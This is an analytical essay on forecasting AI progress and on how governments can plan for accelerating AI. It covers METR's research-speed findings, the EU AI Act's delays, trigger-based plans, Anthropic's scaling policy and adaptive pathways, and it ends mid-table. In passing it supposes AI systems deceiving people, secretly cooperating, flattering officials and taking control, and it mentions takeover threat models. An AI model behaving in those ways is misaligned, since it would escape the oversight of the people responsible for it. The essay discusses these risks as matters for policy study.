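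According to Mother Jones, the idea that AI might overthrow a government within months is an outlier even among people who worry about extreme risks, most of whom expect such dangers in a few years. The magazine also notes that these people form a small circle, so similar forecasts from several of them may not be independent.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have made mistakes in both directions. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, and later changed the date to 2040. In 2020, the researcher Ajeya Cotra published a median forecast of 2050 for AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. Nobody can yet judge that date, but one important input was far too low. According to a retrospective quoted in the comments on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Cotra's approach assumed algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when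 the real figure was 200%. Over five years, 30% a year produces less than a fourfold gain, and 200% a 243-fold gain.

AI 2027 made enough specific predictions for its authors to grade it after less than a year. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so a year of the scenario was taking about 18 months. They later raised this estimate to about 75%, using data to July 2026. They had expected the best score on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified to reach 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. They had predicted $18 billion in annualised revenue for OpenAI, which had about $20 billion.

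Participants in a separate 2025 forecasting survey made the same two kinds of error. They overestimated the year-end SWE-bench score, predicting 88% when the actual score was 81%, and underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

An average such as 65% also depends on which predictions it includes. The blog Second Thoughts points out that AI's effect on software research was only 17% of the predicted level, and that much of the average came from benchmarks and data centre construction. One of the forecasters replied that revenue had since exceeded the scenario's prediction. Neither figure tests the most important prediction, that progress would accelerate sharply once AI took over coding, because the scenario places this in 2027.

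In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert was making the opposite error and substantially underestimating progress. This is a reason to give less weight to the panel's later dates, but not to replace them with 2027, since experts who are wrong about benchmarks could still be right about how long AI will take to master every occupation.

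AI might eventually make better forecasts than people. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. But planners often need conditional forecasts, such as how much a new law would delay a milestone. About a year before that report, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions. Researchers don't yet know how far newer systems have improved.

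### Evidence that forecasters cannot see

The strongest models are usually unreleased, so people outside the companies forecast from old data. When Lifland and his colleagues made their August forecast, Anthropic had already trained at least one of the models behind METR's findings, according to The Indian Express, but the public had no scores for it. Some forecasters have private information. Kokotajlo said in December 2025 that his pointed to earlier dates, but his readers could not evaluate it.

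Secrecy also makes it hard to compare companies. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that Google's newest public models caught up with its rivals' in late 2026. This could mean that using better AI in research gives a company less of an advantage than people assumed, or only that the rivals were not releasing their best models.

Redactions also make forecasting harder, because Anthropic removed details of possible bottlenecks from METR's report that a forecaster needs to extend Anthropic's current pace into 2027. According to Mother Jones, Cotra, who now works at METR, agrees that people need "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

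Later in November, OpenAI published richer data and reached a more modest conclusion than Anthropic. It found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's main one. Forecasters cannot tell how much of the difference between the two companies' results is real, because they can see far less of Anthropic's evidence.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

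Even an accurate forecast may not come true if people act on it. Lifland and his colleagues published their forecast with a call to pause AI development or slow it substantially. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano wants companies to stop work on better algorithms immediately. If companies followed this advice and no Superhuman AI Researcher arrived in 2027, the forecast might still have been right about what would have happened otherwise.

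The AI Futures Project deals with this by forecasting what happens if nobody deliberately slows down. This makes the forecast's meaning clearer but its accuracy harder to check. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a second essay on slowing the industry in late 2026, according to thezvi's *AI #197*. If companies slow down partly or only for a few months, forecasters will disagree about how much of any delay the slowdown caused.

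Forecasting an early date for an AI milestone can speed up progress by strengthening the feedback loops that involve money and competition. To predict the actual date, forecasters therefore have to predict how people will respond to forecasts, including their own.

### Did forecasters overreact to METR's report?

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but by 22 November he thought people were changing their forecasts too quickly. He argues that METR's report is evidence about automating AI research, not about superintelligence. Getting from a Superhuman AI Researcher to TED-AI may require data from fields outside AI, which faster AI research might not provide. If someone already expected that obstacle, the report gives them no reason to stop expecting it.

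Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not for experiments. If the computing power for Anthropic's experiments grew at twice its usual rate, a model by Ryan Greenblatt implies that progress would be 1.24 times as fast without extra help from AI. Tadepalli thinks such growth is very likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive should give them more experiments to run.

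Tadepalli's other main objection is to the productivity figures. To attribute most of the acceleration to AI assistance, he had earlier assumed that it made researchers seven times as fast. In Greenblatt's model, this would mean that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team to keep using the latest models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to working only about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by 10% to 12%. He accepts that the full effect of AI must be larger, because the comparison leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave.

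The more likely a surprising report is to be wrong, the less it should change a forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% chance that AI is already speeding up progress as much as a study reports. The study had a 90% chance of reporting this speedup if it is real, and a 20% chance of reporting it by mistake if it isn't. The forecaster should then raise the probability to about 16%, or to 43% if the chance of a mistake is only 5%. Keeping only the simulations that match METR's estimate treats the chance of a mistake as zero. Lifland and his colleagues did not rely on that method alone, but it gave their earliest date.

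In their defence, they had other evidence, and Kokotajlo had written in December 2025 that he would expect earlier dates if benchmark trends continued or accelerated. The simplest of their November methods also doesn't depend on why Anthropic sped up, and it still gives a date in 2027 if AI's research taste keeps improving at its recent pace. Tadepalli's point about experiments matters more for what happens afterwards, because a company cannot keep increasing its computing power ever faster, whereas AI's contribution could keep growing.

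The blogger thezvi thinks many of the revisions were overdue, because Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in September and people who waited for METR had ignored earlier evidence. But he thinks some people are now overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher that year somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

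## Why step-by-step plans fail when progress accelerates

A government can plan without knowing when an AI milestone will arrive, by learning from each step before it takes the next. The difficulty of forecasting therefore isn't by itself a reason to stop planning sequentially. But people who plan this way make four assumptions:

1. The problem will keep its shape until the current step is finished.
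2. Evidence will arrive before the decision is due.
3. Problems will come one at a time, in a known order.
4. If a step comes late, people can still make good the damage.

Acceleration weakens all four, though some kinds of decision are much less exposed than others.

### How far AI moves during a delay

Suppose a response comes into force after a decision delay D, and the quantity it responds to doubles every T months. By then, the quantity has grown by this factor:

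growth during the delay = 2^(D/T)

METR's time horizons have doubled about every seven months on the trend since 2019, and about every four months by more recent estimates. The table shows how many times longer the horizon becomes while a government prepares its response.

| Decision delay | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
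| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 1 year | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 2 years | 11 times | 64 times |
| 3 years | 35 times | 512 times |

Because growth compounds, halving a delay cuts the growth during it by much more than half. A government that cuts its delay from two years to one faces eightfold growth instead of 64-fold. It would also face eightfold growth if it kept the two-year delay but each doubling in AI progress took eight months instead of four.

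These figures assume a constant doubling time. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, a two-year delay contains almost nine doublings, and the horizon grows about 400-fold. Officials can then no longer expect the next two years to bring the same multiple as the last two, as they could under steady growth, and the same procedure leaves them further behind each time they use it.

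The formula also gives the decision horizon. If a plan's assumptions hold until AI's time horizon has grown eightfold, they last for three doublings, which take 21 months at the slower pace and 12 months at the faster one. A response that takes a year to prepare would then be useful for nine months at the slower pace, but at the faster pace it would be outdated as soon as it was ready.

A 64-fold longer time horizon doesn't make AI 64 times as dangerous. Danger might hardly change until a model can complete a whole cyberattack unaided, and then rise sharply. Defenders can use better models too, and most of the economy adopts AI slowly. The table roughly shows how outdated the facts behind a rule could become, but it doesn't measure how much harm the delay would cause.

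### Why institutions do not speed up to match

The delay would matter less if governments sped up along with AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse instead expect technology to speed up more than human deliberation, a mismatch Forethought calls "asymmetric acceleration". Their compressed version of the Cuban Missile Crisis illustrates the problem. The real crisis lasted 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the Americans had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a quite different and much riskier course.

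Legal procedures can take time however quickly people think. In 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. Forethought suggests this may have been because the agency must announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance, a requirement that better advice would not have shortened.

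AI can speed up reading, analysis and drafting. Suppose these take six months of a two-year process, and consultation, votes and preparation by companies take the other 18. If AI makes the six months of work ten times faster, the whole process still takes 18.6 months. With a four-month doubling time, growth during the delay falls from 64-fold to about 25-fold. To save more time, the government would have to change the procedure, parts of which exist so that people can object.

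### When the problem changes shape

A rule can become outdated when the technology it describes changes. For example, a government might regulate every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. If software efficiency triples each year, developers can build an equally capable model two years later with a ninth of the computing power, and the rule no longer covers it.

Rules about harm can last longer. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on how societies have managed new technologies, points out that a new technology often causes harm in familiar ways. A new industrial process may release a pollutant that regulators already understand and can measure. Most of the hardest environmental disputes of the past half century followed the discovery of a new way of causing harm. People thought chlorofluorocarbons were harmless, for instance, until scientists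 found in the 1970s that these chemicals could destroy the ozone layer.

A law against discrimination in hiring should remain useful through many generations of AI models, because the harm to the applicant is the same whichever model is used. A law about AI agents that secretly cooperate would be harder to write, because people are still discovering what such agents do.

The article calls AI a "weakly defined" technology, meaning that one name covers many activities with different risks. Legislators who regulate everything under that name may restrict harmless activities and miss dangerous ones. Small technical changes, which come sooner when progress is faster, can also take an activity outside the rules, as happened with clumsy attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research.

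### When evidence arrives too late

The British scholar David Collingridge described a similar problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young enough to control, people don't know enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). According to a passage quoted by the Technology Liberation Front (2018), this is because the economy and society have by then come to depend on the technology.

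Acceleration can remove the time between the first evidence of a harm and the point when the technology is too entrenched to change. Suppose a harm takes three years to develop in each user, and the technology becomes entrenched after five. The government then has two years to act on the evidence. If adoption happens twice as fast, the technology becomes entrenched after two and a half years, six months before the first evidence appears. Faster research alone doesn't have this effect, because entrenchment depends on how quickly people come to rely on the technology.

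Lawyers call a related idea the "pacing problem". In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), Marchant argues that technology is developing ever faster while legal oversight is, if anything, slowing down. Legislatures are often gridlocked, regulations are hard to change, and courts are slow. As a result, some problems fall under obsolete rules and others have no meaningful oversight.

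The Technology Liberation Front treats Collingridge's dilemma as, in a sense, another name for the pacing problem. The two overlap but call for different remedies. For example, a parliament that could pass a law in a day would have solved the pacing problem, but it might still not know which law to pass.

Collingridge proposed ways to keep technology controllable despite his dilemma, including keeping several technical options open and designing technologies that tolerate errors. Genus and Stirling complain that people often cite the dilemma but neglect these remedies. They add that decision-makers can avoid some big mistakes by learning from similar decisions, even when they know little about the new technology itself.

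The record since 1980 is also better than the dilemma might suggest. Collingridge considered nuclear power the dilemma's clearest example, yet *Social Control of Technological Risks* judges the safety record of civilian nuclear power a remarkable success, despite the Chernobyl disaster. Because operators could not predict every way a reactor might fail, they relied on several layers of precaution in equipment, procedures and training. Biologists paused early experiments in recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, while experts assessed the risks.

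In these cases, governments or researchers could act on weak evidence because they had strong means of control. Nuclear power depended on fairly few sites, and public agencies funded much of the biological research. The most capable AI models also come from a few companies with large data centres, which makes precautions easier to impose. But private investors pay for most of the work, and a company that pauses may lose customers to its rivals.

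### When several problems arrive together

MacAskill and Moorhouse call developments "grand challenges" if how we handle them could greatly affect the present and future. These include new weapons, attempts to seize power with AI, the legal status of digital minds and claims to resources in space. Forethought describes a compressed twentieth century in which about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic bomb test. In that version, the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union all appear within eight months.

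A backlog can make the delay much longer even if each problem takes no longer to solve. Suppose a government office needs six months to deal with one problem, and a new problem arrives each year. If problems start to arrive ten times as often, the office can still deal with only two of the ten that arrive each year. By the tenth problem, the delay between a problem appearing and the office resolving it, D in the delay formula, has risen from six months to about four years.

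A government can avoid this backlog by setting up more offices, provided the problems are separate. For example, different teams can fix software flaws in different programs. Grand challenges are harder to divide up, because an office that deals with one can make another office's job harder. AI surveillance might help the police find someone building a biological weapon, but it could also help an authoritarian government find dissidents. Giving digital minds more freedom might reduce their incentive to deceive people, but it could also make it easier for AI systems to take control.

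Planners must also guess what order the problems will come in. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people to be able to seize power with AI's help before AI could do so alone, because the people would already have some power. They also expect nanotechnology to come late. These guesses are reasonable, but Forethought warns that its list leaves out technologies nobody has imagined. A planner who finishes with one danger before looking at the next could be working on the wrong one.

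### When a late step cannot be made good

Regulators have often started late and caught up. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives the example of cars, millions of which were polluting the air before governments made manufacturers clean them up. According to the article, catching up works only if the environment does not collapse or change irreversibly in the meantime.

Some AI policies work only if they are adopted in time. If a government requires labels on AI-generated images two years late, people lose two years of protection, but the rule can still work from then on. But if anyone can download a dangerous model for two years before the government restricts its release, the government can't recall the copies. Similarly, a law against using AI to seize power can't be enforced against someone who has already seized it and controls the courts.

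Faster progress makes a late decision more harmful in both cases, because more happens during the same delay. But the plan fails completely only when the delay allows something irreversible to happen. A government therefore doesn't need to hurry every decision about AI. It can wait for good evidence before deciding about labels, but it may have to decide about a dangerous release before anyone can prove the danger.

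### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has gone through a long series of steps, some of which have yet to take effect.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act |
| June 2024 | The EU adopts the Act |
| February 2025 | Eight prohibitions take effect, including a ban on social scoring |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for providers of general-purpose AI models |
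| November 2025 | The Commission proposes postponing the duties for high-risk systems |
| July 2026 | The postponement becomes law |
| August 2026 | The Commission gains the power to fine providers of general-purpose models |
| December 2027 | Duties begin for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software |
| August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices |

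The adoption date comes from EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, and most of the later dates from Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). According to the National Law Review, the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The postponement entered into force six days before that deadline and moved it back 16 months to December 2027, more than six and a half years after the Commission's proposal. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, it will grow 16-fold during the delay alone.

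The problem changed while legislators were working on it. The Commission's proposal, made 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, classified AI mainly by its use, such as hiring or credit scoring, and contained no specific duties for providers of general-purpose models. Legislators added these duties during the negotiations, and they took effect more than two years before the duties for high-risk systems will. The EU could therefore add a new step and move it ahead of an older one. A plan fixed in 2021 would have included no specific duties for providers of the models that became the centre of the debate.

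The postponement had other causes. Legal 500 reports that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up national authorities. In TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*, the Commission's Henna Virkkunen says the postponement was meant to get standards and guidelines ready first and was not a retreat from the rules. The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity is to just delay most of it* reports that the lawyer Joerg Heidrich considers the original deadline practically impossible to meet.

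The high-risk part of the plan fell behind because it depended on an earlier step that was late. This would have been a problem even if AI had not advanced. The Act is good evidence that decision delays can be very long, but it doesn't show that accelerating progress caused the postponement. Acceleration could still cause problems later if the finished standards describe the systems of 2025 rather than those of 2027.

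In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the EU has only given itself more time. She thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes more cosmetic than real. If she is right, the EU has missed the main benefit of taking one step at a time, which is the chance to correct the plan.

Some effects of the delay will also be hard to undo. According to Legal 500, a high-risk system already in use before the new deadline becomes subject to the duties only if its design later changes significantly, although further rules apply to systems for public authorities. A company could therefore introduce recruitment software during the 16 extra months, leave its design unchanged and avoid the duties. Fast progress might reduce this problem, because companies will have to redesign their software to keep up with competitors.

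### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act is much narrower. It requires the developers of the most powerful models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). That is about 18 months after the legislature's vote, whereas the AI Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems start 41 months after the EU adopted it.

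A developer can publish a safety plan or report an incident before anyone agrees on a technical standard. The EU AI Act's prohibitions don't depend on such a standard either, and they applied less than eight months after the Act was adopted. The parts of the Act that depend on standards and new authorities take longer. Legislators who want a short delay can therefore start with duties that companies can carry out without further instructions.

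If horizons double every four months, they still grow more than 20-fold in eighteen months. But a duty to report serious incidents should survive that growth better than a detailed test for a particular kind of model, because officials will want to know about a serious incident whichever model caused it.

### Whether governments could act faster

Governments can act much faster than the AI Act's timetable suggests. When attackers learned of the PHP flaws in October 2026, public authorities took websites offline within days. The EU also moved quickly to postpone the high-risk duties. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) is dated 19 November 2025, and the final law was in force just over eight months later. *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* (Pala, 2026) reports that legislators fast-tracked the law because companies and member states doubted they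 would be ready. The law also bans AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent.

A response that takes only a month allows little growth, even with a four-month doubling time. But governments can't avoid long delays by treating every AI problem as an emergency. Officials usually declare an emergency after they see the harm, which is too late if the harm is irreversible. They can also give urgent attention to only a few problems at once. And they act fastest when they already know what to do. In the PHP case, volunteers had already prepared a fix, and in the EU's case, much of the work was changing dates in an existing law.

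Another way to keep rules from becoming outdated is to make them broad. A duty to take reasonable precautions doesn't mention any particular model, so it can apply to systems nobody had imagined when the legislature wrote it. Marchant and Carter's *Principles-Based Regulation and Emerging Technology* (2011), in the same book as Marchant's chapter, discusses this approach.

Broad rules go out of date more slowly, but someone still has to decide what they mean for each new system. The AI Act's high-risk duties are fairly general, and companies were waiting for standards that would tell them how to comply, so part of the delay had moved from writing the law to interpreting it. Courts can settle the meaning after something has gone wrong, but this works only where people can repair the harm.

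Acting early is also risky, because a mistake in the first law may last for decades. MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to set norms for space before an intelligence explosion, partly because such norms tend to last. According to Forethought, the last significant international agreement on space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. A bad agreement might have lasted just as long. Even the record of nuclear safety doesn't simply support precaution, since *Social Control of Technological Risks* accepts that some of the precautions may be excessively costly or ineffective.

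The danger of early mistakes is a good reason to prefer measures that are easy to reverse. A legislature can repeal a reporting duty with little lasting damage, whereas undoing a treaty may require the consent of every country that signed it. But if waiting could also lead to something irreversible, planners have to compare the risk of acting too early with the risk of acting too late, and they can't assume that doing nothing is the cautious choice.

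### Leaving the planning to later AI

If AI becomes much better than people at planning, planning today might seem like wasted effort, since people could concentrate on making AI safe and leave the other problems to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems. For example, if AI will soon transform drug discovery, searching for new drugs by hand today can make a difference only until then.

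They reply that other problems can't wait. Some will come before AI is good enough to solve them. A group might use a moderately capable AI to take over a country, and the group would then control any more capable AI that might have helped to restore democracy. For other problems, AI may arrive in time to give advice but too late for anyone to act on it. Treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate, and leaders who take office before an intelligence explosion may still be in office when it happens.

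Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows which country will develop superintelligence first, because the winner would no longer have a reason to make them. For example, the United States and China might each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it gets there first. Forethought argues that a country should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of them. The average share is the same, but the guarantee removes the risk of ending up with nothing.

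People can also prepare to use AI advice before it is available. Officials may be slow to trust a new system, or may follow only the advice they like. A system that flatters politicians would make this worse. Forethought therefore recommends working now on how AI advisers should behave and on giving officials secure access to them. When progress is very rapid, getting useful advice even a few months earlier could matter a great deal.

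This reply is convincing where the delay comes from negotiations, elections or training people, because better analysis does little to shorten them. It is less convincing where it depends on a particular order of events. For instance, if trustworthy AI planners arrived before the means to seize power, people could safely leave more of the problem to the AI. People planning now can't know which will come first, so they have to compare the harm from preparing unnecessarily with the harm from being unprepared. Drafting a treaty that AI later improves wastes some diplomats' time. If no draft exists when countries need one, they may have to negotiate it after one of them has already gained the advantage the treaty was supposed to limit.

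## Ways of planning when the pace is uncertain

A country can draft a treaty without knowing when superintelligence will arrive, but its diplomats still have to decide when to propose it and what to do if AI advances faster than they can act. Planners who can't forecast the date have four main options. They can agree on a warning sign that triggers a prepared response, map out several routes and switch between them, make many preparations at once, or slow AI progress until their institutions can keep up.

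### How early a trigger has to fire

A trigger is an observable condition, named in advance, that sets off a prepared action. Planners decide what level of a measure is critical, work out how long their response takes, and set the trigger low enough that the response is ready before the measure reaches that level. They also settle who takes the measurements and who must act on them, to avoid disputes later.

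If the response takes D months and the measure doubles every T months, the formula is:

trigger level = critical level × 2^(−D/T)

With a six-month response, the trigger must fire at about a third of the critical level if the measure doubles every four months, and at an eighth if it doubles every two. The table gives the trigger as a share of the critical level:

| Response time | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every four months | Doubling every two months |
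|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 91% | 84% | 71% |
| 6 months | 55% | 35% | 13% |
| 1 year | 30% | 13% | 1.6% |
| 2 years | 9% | 1.6% | 0.02% |

Suppose a government wants new controls in force before AI agents reach a 50% time horizon of one working month, or about 167 hours, and needs six months to introduce them. It should start when the horizon reaches 59 hours if horizons double every four months, but at 21 hours if they double every two.

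If the government chooses 59 hours and the doubling time then falls to two months, agents reach the critical level after three months, when the response is only half ready. If it chooses 21 hours and the doubling time stays at four months, the controls are ready six months early. Cautious planners therefore assume the fastest pace they find plausible and accept that they will often act sooner than necessary.

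A trigger of this kind stops working if progress becomes fast enough. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that if r stayed at recent estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 after full automation, and nothing else held research back, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A four-month doubling time would shrink to 12 days, so a response that takes six months would have to begin at about 1/33,000 of the critical level. They conclude that governments must prepare responses in advance and activate them as evidence emerges, which in effect means cutting the response time, D, to weeks.

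### Measurement errors and false alarms

A trigger also needs a reliable measurement. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so METR could not have told the government whether that model had passed either trigger in the example. The problem may get worse, as Kinniment and colleagues describe the capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure" in the full title of their November revision.

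Measurement errors cause false alarms as well as missed alarms. If officials take a measurement every month and each has a 3% chance of setting off the trigger by mistake, the chance of at least one false alarm in two years is about 52%. Waiting for a second reading to confirm the first would remove nearly all the false alarms if the errors were independent, but if the measure doubles every four months, it would grow another 19% in the meantime.

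Officials should decide how sure to be before they act by weighing the cost of a response against the loss it would prevent. If a response costs $1 billion and prevents a $20 billion loss, it is worth making whenever the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 5%. But most alarms near that threshold would be false, and a government that shut down research each time would soon lose public support.

Splitting the response into two stages reduces this problem. Suppose five of the six months go to work that is easy to abandon, such as drafting rules and hiring inspectors. The government can start that work at 35% of the critical level and impose nothing on companies until 84%, a month before the deadline. A false alarm at the first stage then wastes only some officials' time.

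### Anthropic's trigger for faster research

Anthropic has used a trigger plan in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks. Earlier versions of the policy set capability levels and the safeguards each one required. Anthropic also committed to pausing development if it could not provide those safeguards, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

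Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the earlier commitments, defends the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not adopt similar rules. A critic replies in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on the old commitments and that Anthropic may have benefited from their trust. Both points count against this kind of trigger, because a company under competitive pressure can cancel the prepared action before the trigger fires, and outsiders can't stop it.

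The present policy still has a threshold for automated research, which Zinner (2026) details in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Anthropic can meet it either by having a model that could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or by making, or expecting to make, two years' worth of normal progress in one. The second way also requires that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the speed-up and that the trend seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

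The words "or expect" matter because a doubling takes time to become visible. If the pace doubled overnight, a comparison over the previous 12 months would show only a 1.5-fold increase after six months and the full doubling after a year. By then, the faster research would have produced new models.

Anthropic's statements in 2026 show how hard the threshold was to apply:

| Date | Statement |
|---|---|
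| 14 August | Anthropic's risk report puts the acceleration at less than twofold |
| 26 October | Anthropic warns investors that it may notice a significant acceleration only after it has happened |
| 2 November | Anthropic adds that this has already happened in the past |
| 5 November | METR finds it plausible that the models of 15 July had crossed the threshold |
| 9 November | Anthropic judges that Claude Mythos 5.2 does not meet the threshold, but calls this uncertain |
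| 10 November | Anthropic tells investors that it has met the threshold |

The last two entries are compatible because the first of them concerns a single model, while the second concerns the company's overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build. Zinner, who quotes the filing of 10 November, found no separate announcement on Anthropic's website.

According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low in August, but was less confident than before because its models had become too capable for its best tests of individual tasks. The private version of its report was also less definite than the public one. Brinsa reports that Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

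METR calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration from one of the private report's indicators. The difference between 1.97 and the threshold of 2 means little when METR's own range for the October pace was 1.3 to 3, but it could determine whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the July models were low. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking that those models had not crossed the threshold. Thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR, commenting in November on the newer evidence, thought the company had crossed it by then.

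If the July models had crossed the threshold, Anthropic's determination came almost four months late, which is about one doubling of METR's time horizon. It would probably have come even later if the policy had required Anthropic to observe the doubling rather than expect it. But outsiders have a harder time checking an expectation. Anthropic's forecasts for future models were among the evidence it removed from METR's assessment of its pace, and the filing does not specify which models Anthropic means or when they will arrive.

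Crossing the threshold also did not set off an immediate, specific action. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic planned to have made its AI harder to steal by then, and to be monitoring everything inside its own AI development. Its plans also include using adversarial tests to look for hidden faults in its models' behaviour. But after announcing that it had met the threshold, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications". In a well-designed trigger plan, that evaluation would be finished before the threshold was met.

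Anthropic found a more useful measure than waiting for full automation. METR, in its review of the company's February report, had objected that Anthropic overlooked the possibility that research could speed up a lot before AI could do all of it. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic also replaced its simple threshold definitions with more detailed ones. The added detail makes the thresholds easier to apply, but Anthropic can still move them because it writes the definitions itself.

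### Adaptive pathways

A trigger plan usually leads to one response, but water engineers have developed a way to plan a sequence of responses without fixing the dates. Their dams and dykes must last through decades of uncertain climate change. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues, 2013) describes the method and applies it to water management in the Rhine delta in the Netherlands. The method belongs to a field called decision-making under deep uncertainty, which deals with cases where people cannot agree on the probabilities.

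Planners start by listing possible measures and asking under what conditions each would stop meeting its goal. Haasnoot and colleagues call those conditions an adaptation tipping point. The planners use several scenarios to estimate when each tipping point might arrive, which gives every measure a range of "sell-by dates". They then map the routes from one measure to the next, choose the first steps, and decide which signs would lead them to switch.

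The invented example below is a coastal town that might face a slow or a fast rise in sea level.

| Measure | Protects up to a rise of | Time to build | Lasts at 5 mm a year | Lasts at 15 mm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present dyke | 30 cm | Already built | 60 years | 20 years |
| Higher dyke | 70 cm | 5 years | 140 years | 47 years |
| Storm barrier | 150 cm | 15 years | 300 years | 100 years |

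At the faster rate, the sea rises 7.5 cm while the town builds the higher dyke, so work on it must begin once the sea has risen 22.5 cm. Work on the barrier must begin at 47.5 cm. The sea would reach these levels after 15 and 32 years if it rose quickly, and after 45 and 95 years if it rose slowly. The town doesn't need to know which will happen, because it can measure the sea level to decide when to start each project instead of fixing the dates in advance.

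The one thing the town should do immediately is keep houses off the land where the barrier would go, because building there may force it to give up that route. Keeping the land free costs little even if the barrier is never needed.

For AI, a government might start by requiring developers to report incidents, then require independent testing before a company uses a model internally, and finally limit how quickly companies expand automated research. To keep the later steps available, it could pass the legal powers for each step early and develop the technical means to enforce them. Chan and colleagues suggest, for example, that governments work with data centre operators on ways to pause particular AI research workloads.

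The method's main weakness is that it works only if each measure lasts longer than the next one takes to prepare. The town has decades to prepare. If a rule about AI stays adequate for only a year and the next one takes a year to prepare, officials have to start preparing the next rule on the day the first takes effect. If progress went twice as fast, the first rule would last six months, and they would have to start on the next one six months before the first took effect.

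Planners also need to know roughly where the tipping points are. Engineers can calculate how high water must rise to overtop a dyke, but nobody knows how capable AI must become before incident reports are no longer enough. Anyone can measure the sea level, whereas much of the evidence about AI is inside the companies developing it. Adaptive pathways are therefore better suited to matters such as employment, where change is slower and public data exist, than to the control of automated AI research.

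### Preparing for 2027 and for much later

A government can reduce its decision delay by doing several jobs at once. In the example at the start of the argument, the government studied a risk for a year and then spent another year on a law. If it drafted the law and hired inspectors during the study, it might pass the law three months after the study ended. This would cut the delay from 24 months to 15. With a four-month doubling time, growth during the delay would fall from 64-fold to about 13-fold. However, some of the work would be wasted if the study found that a different law, or none, was necessary.

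Governments can't prepare for everything, so they must choose among plans. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi argues that a plan is bad if it would take too long to work if the crucial events happen in 2027. A plan is also bad if it relies on them happening that year and has no fallback if they come later.

The invented scores below show how a plan can pass both tests. They are for three ways to spend the same budget, and 100 is the best possible result.

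| Plan | Crucial events in 2027 | Crucial events in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency programme only | 60 | 10 |
| Long-term reform only | 5 | 80 |
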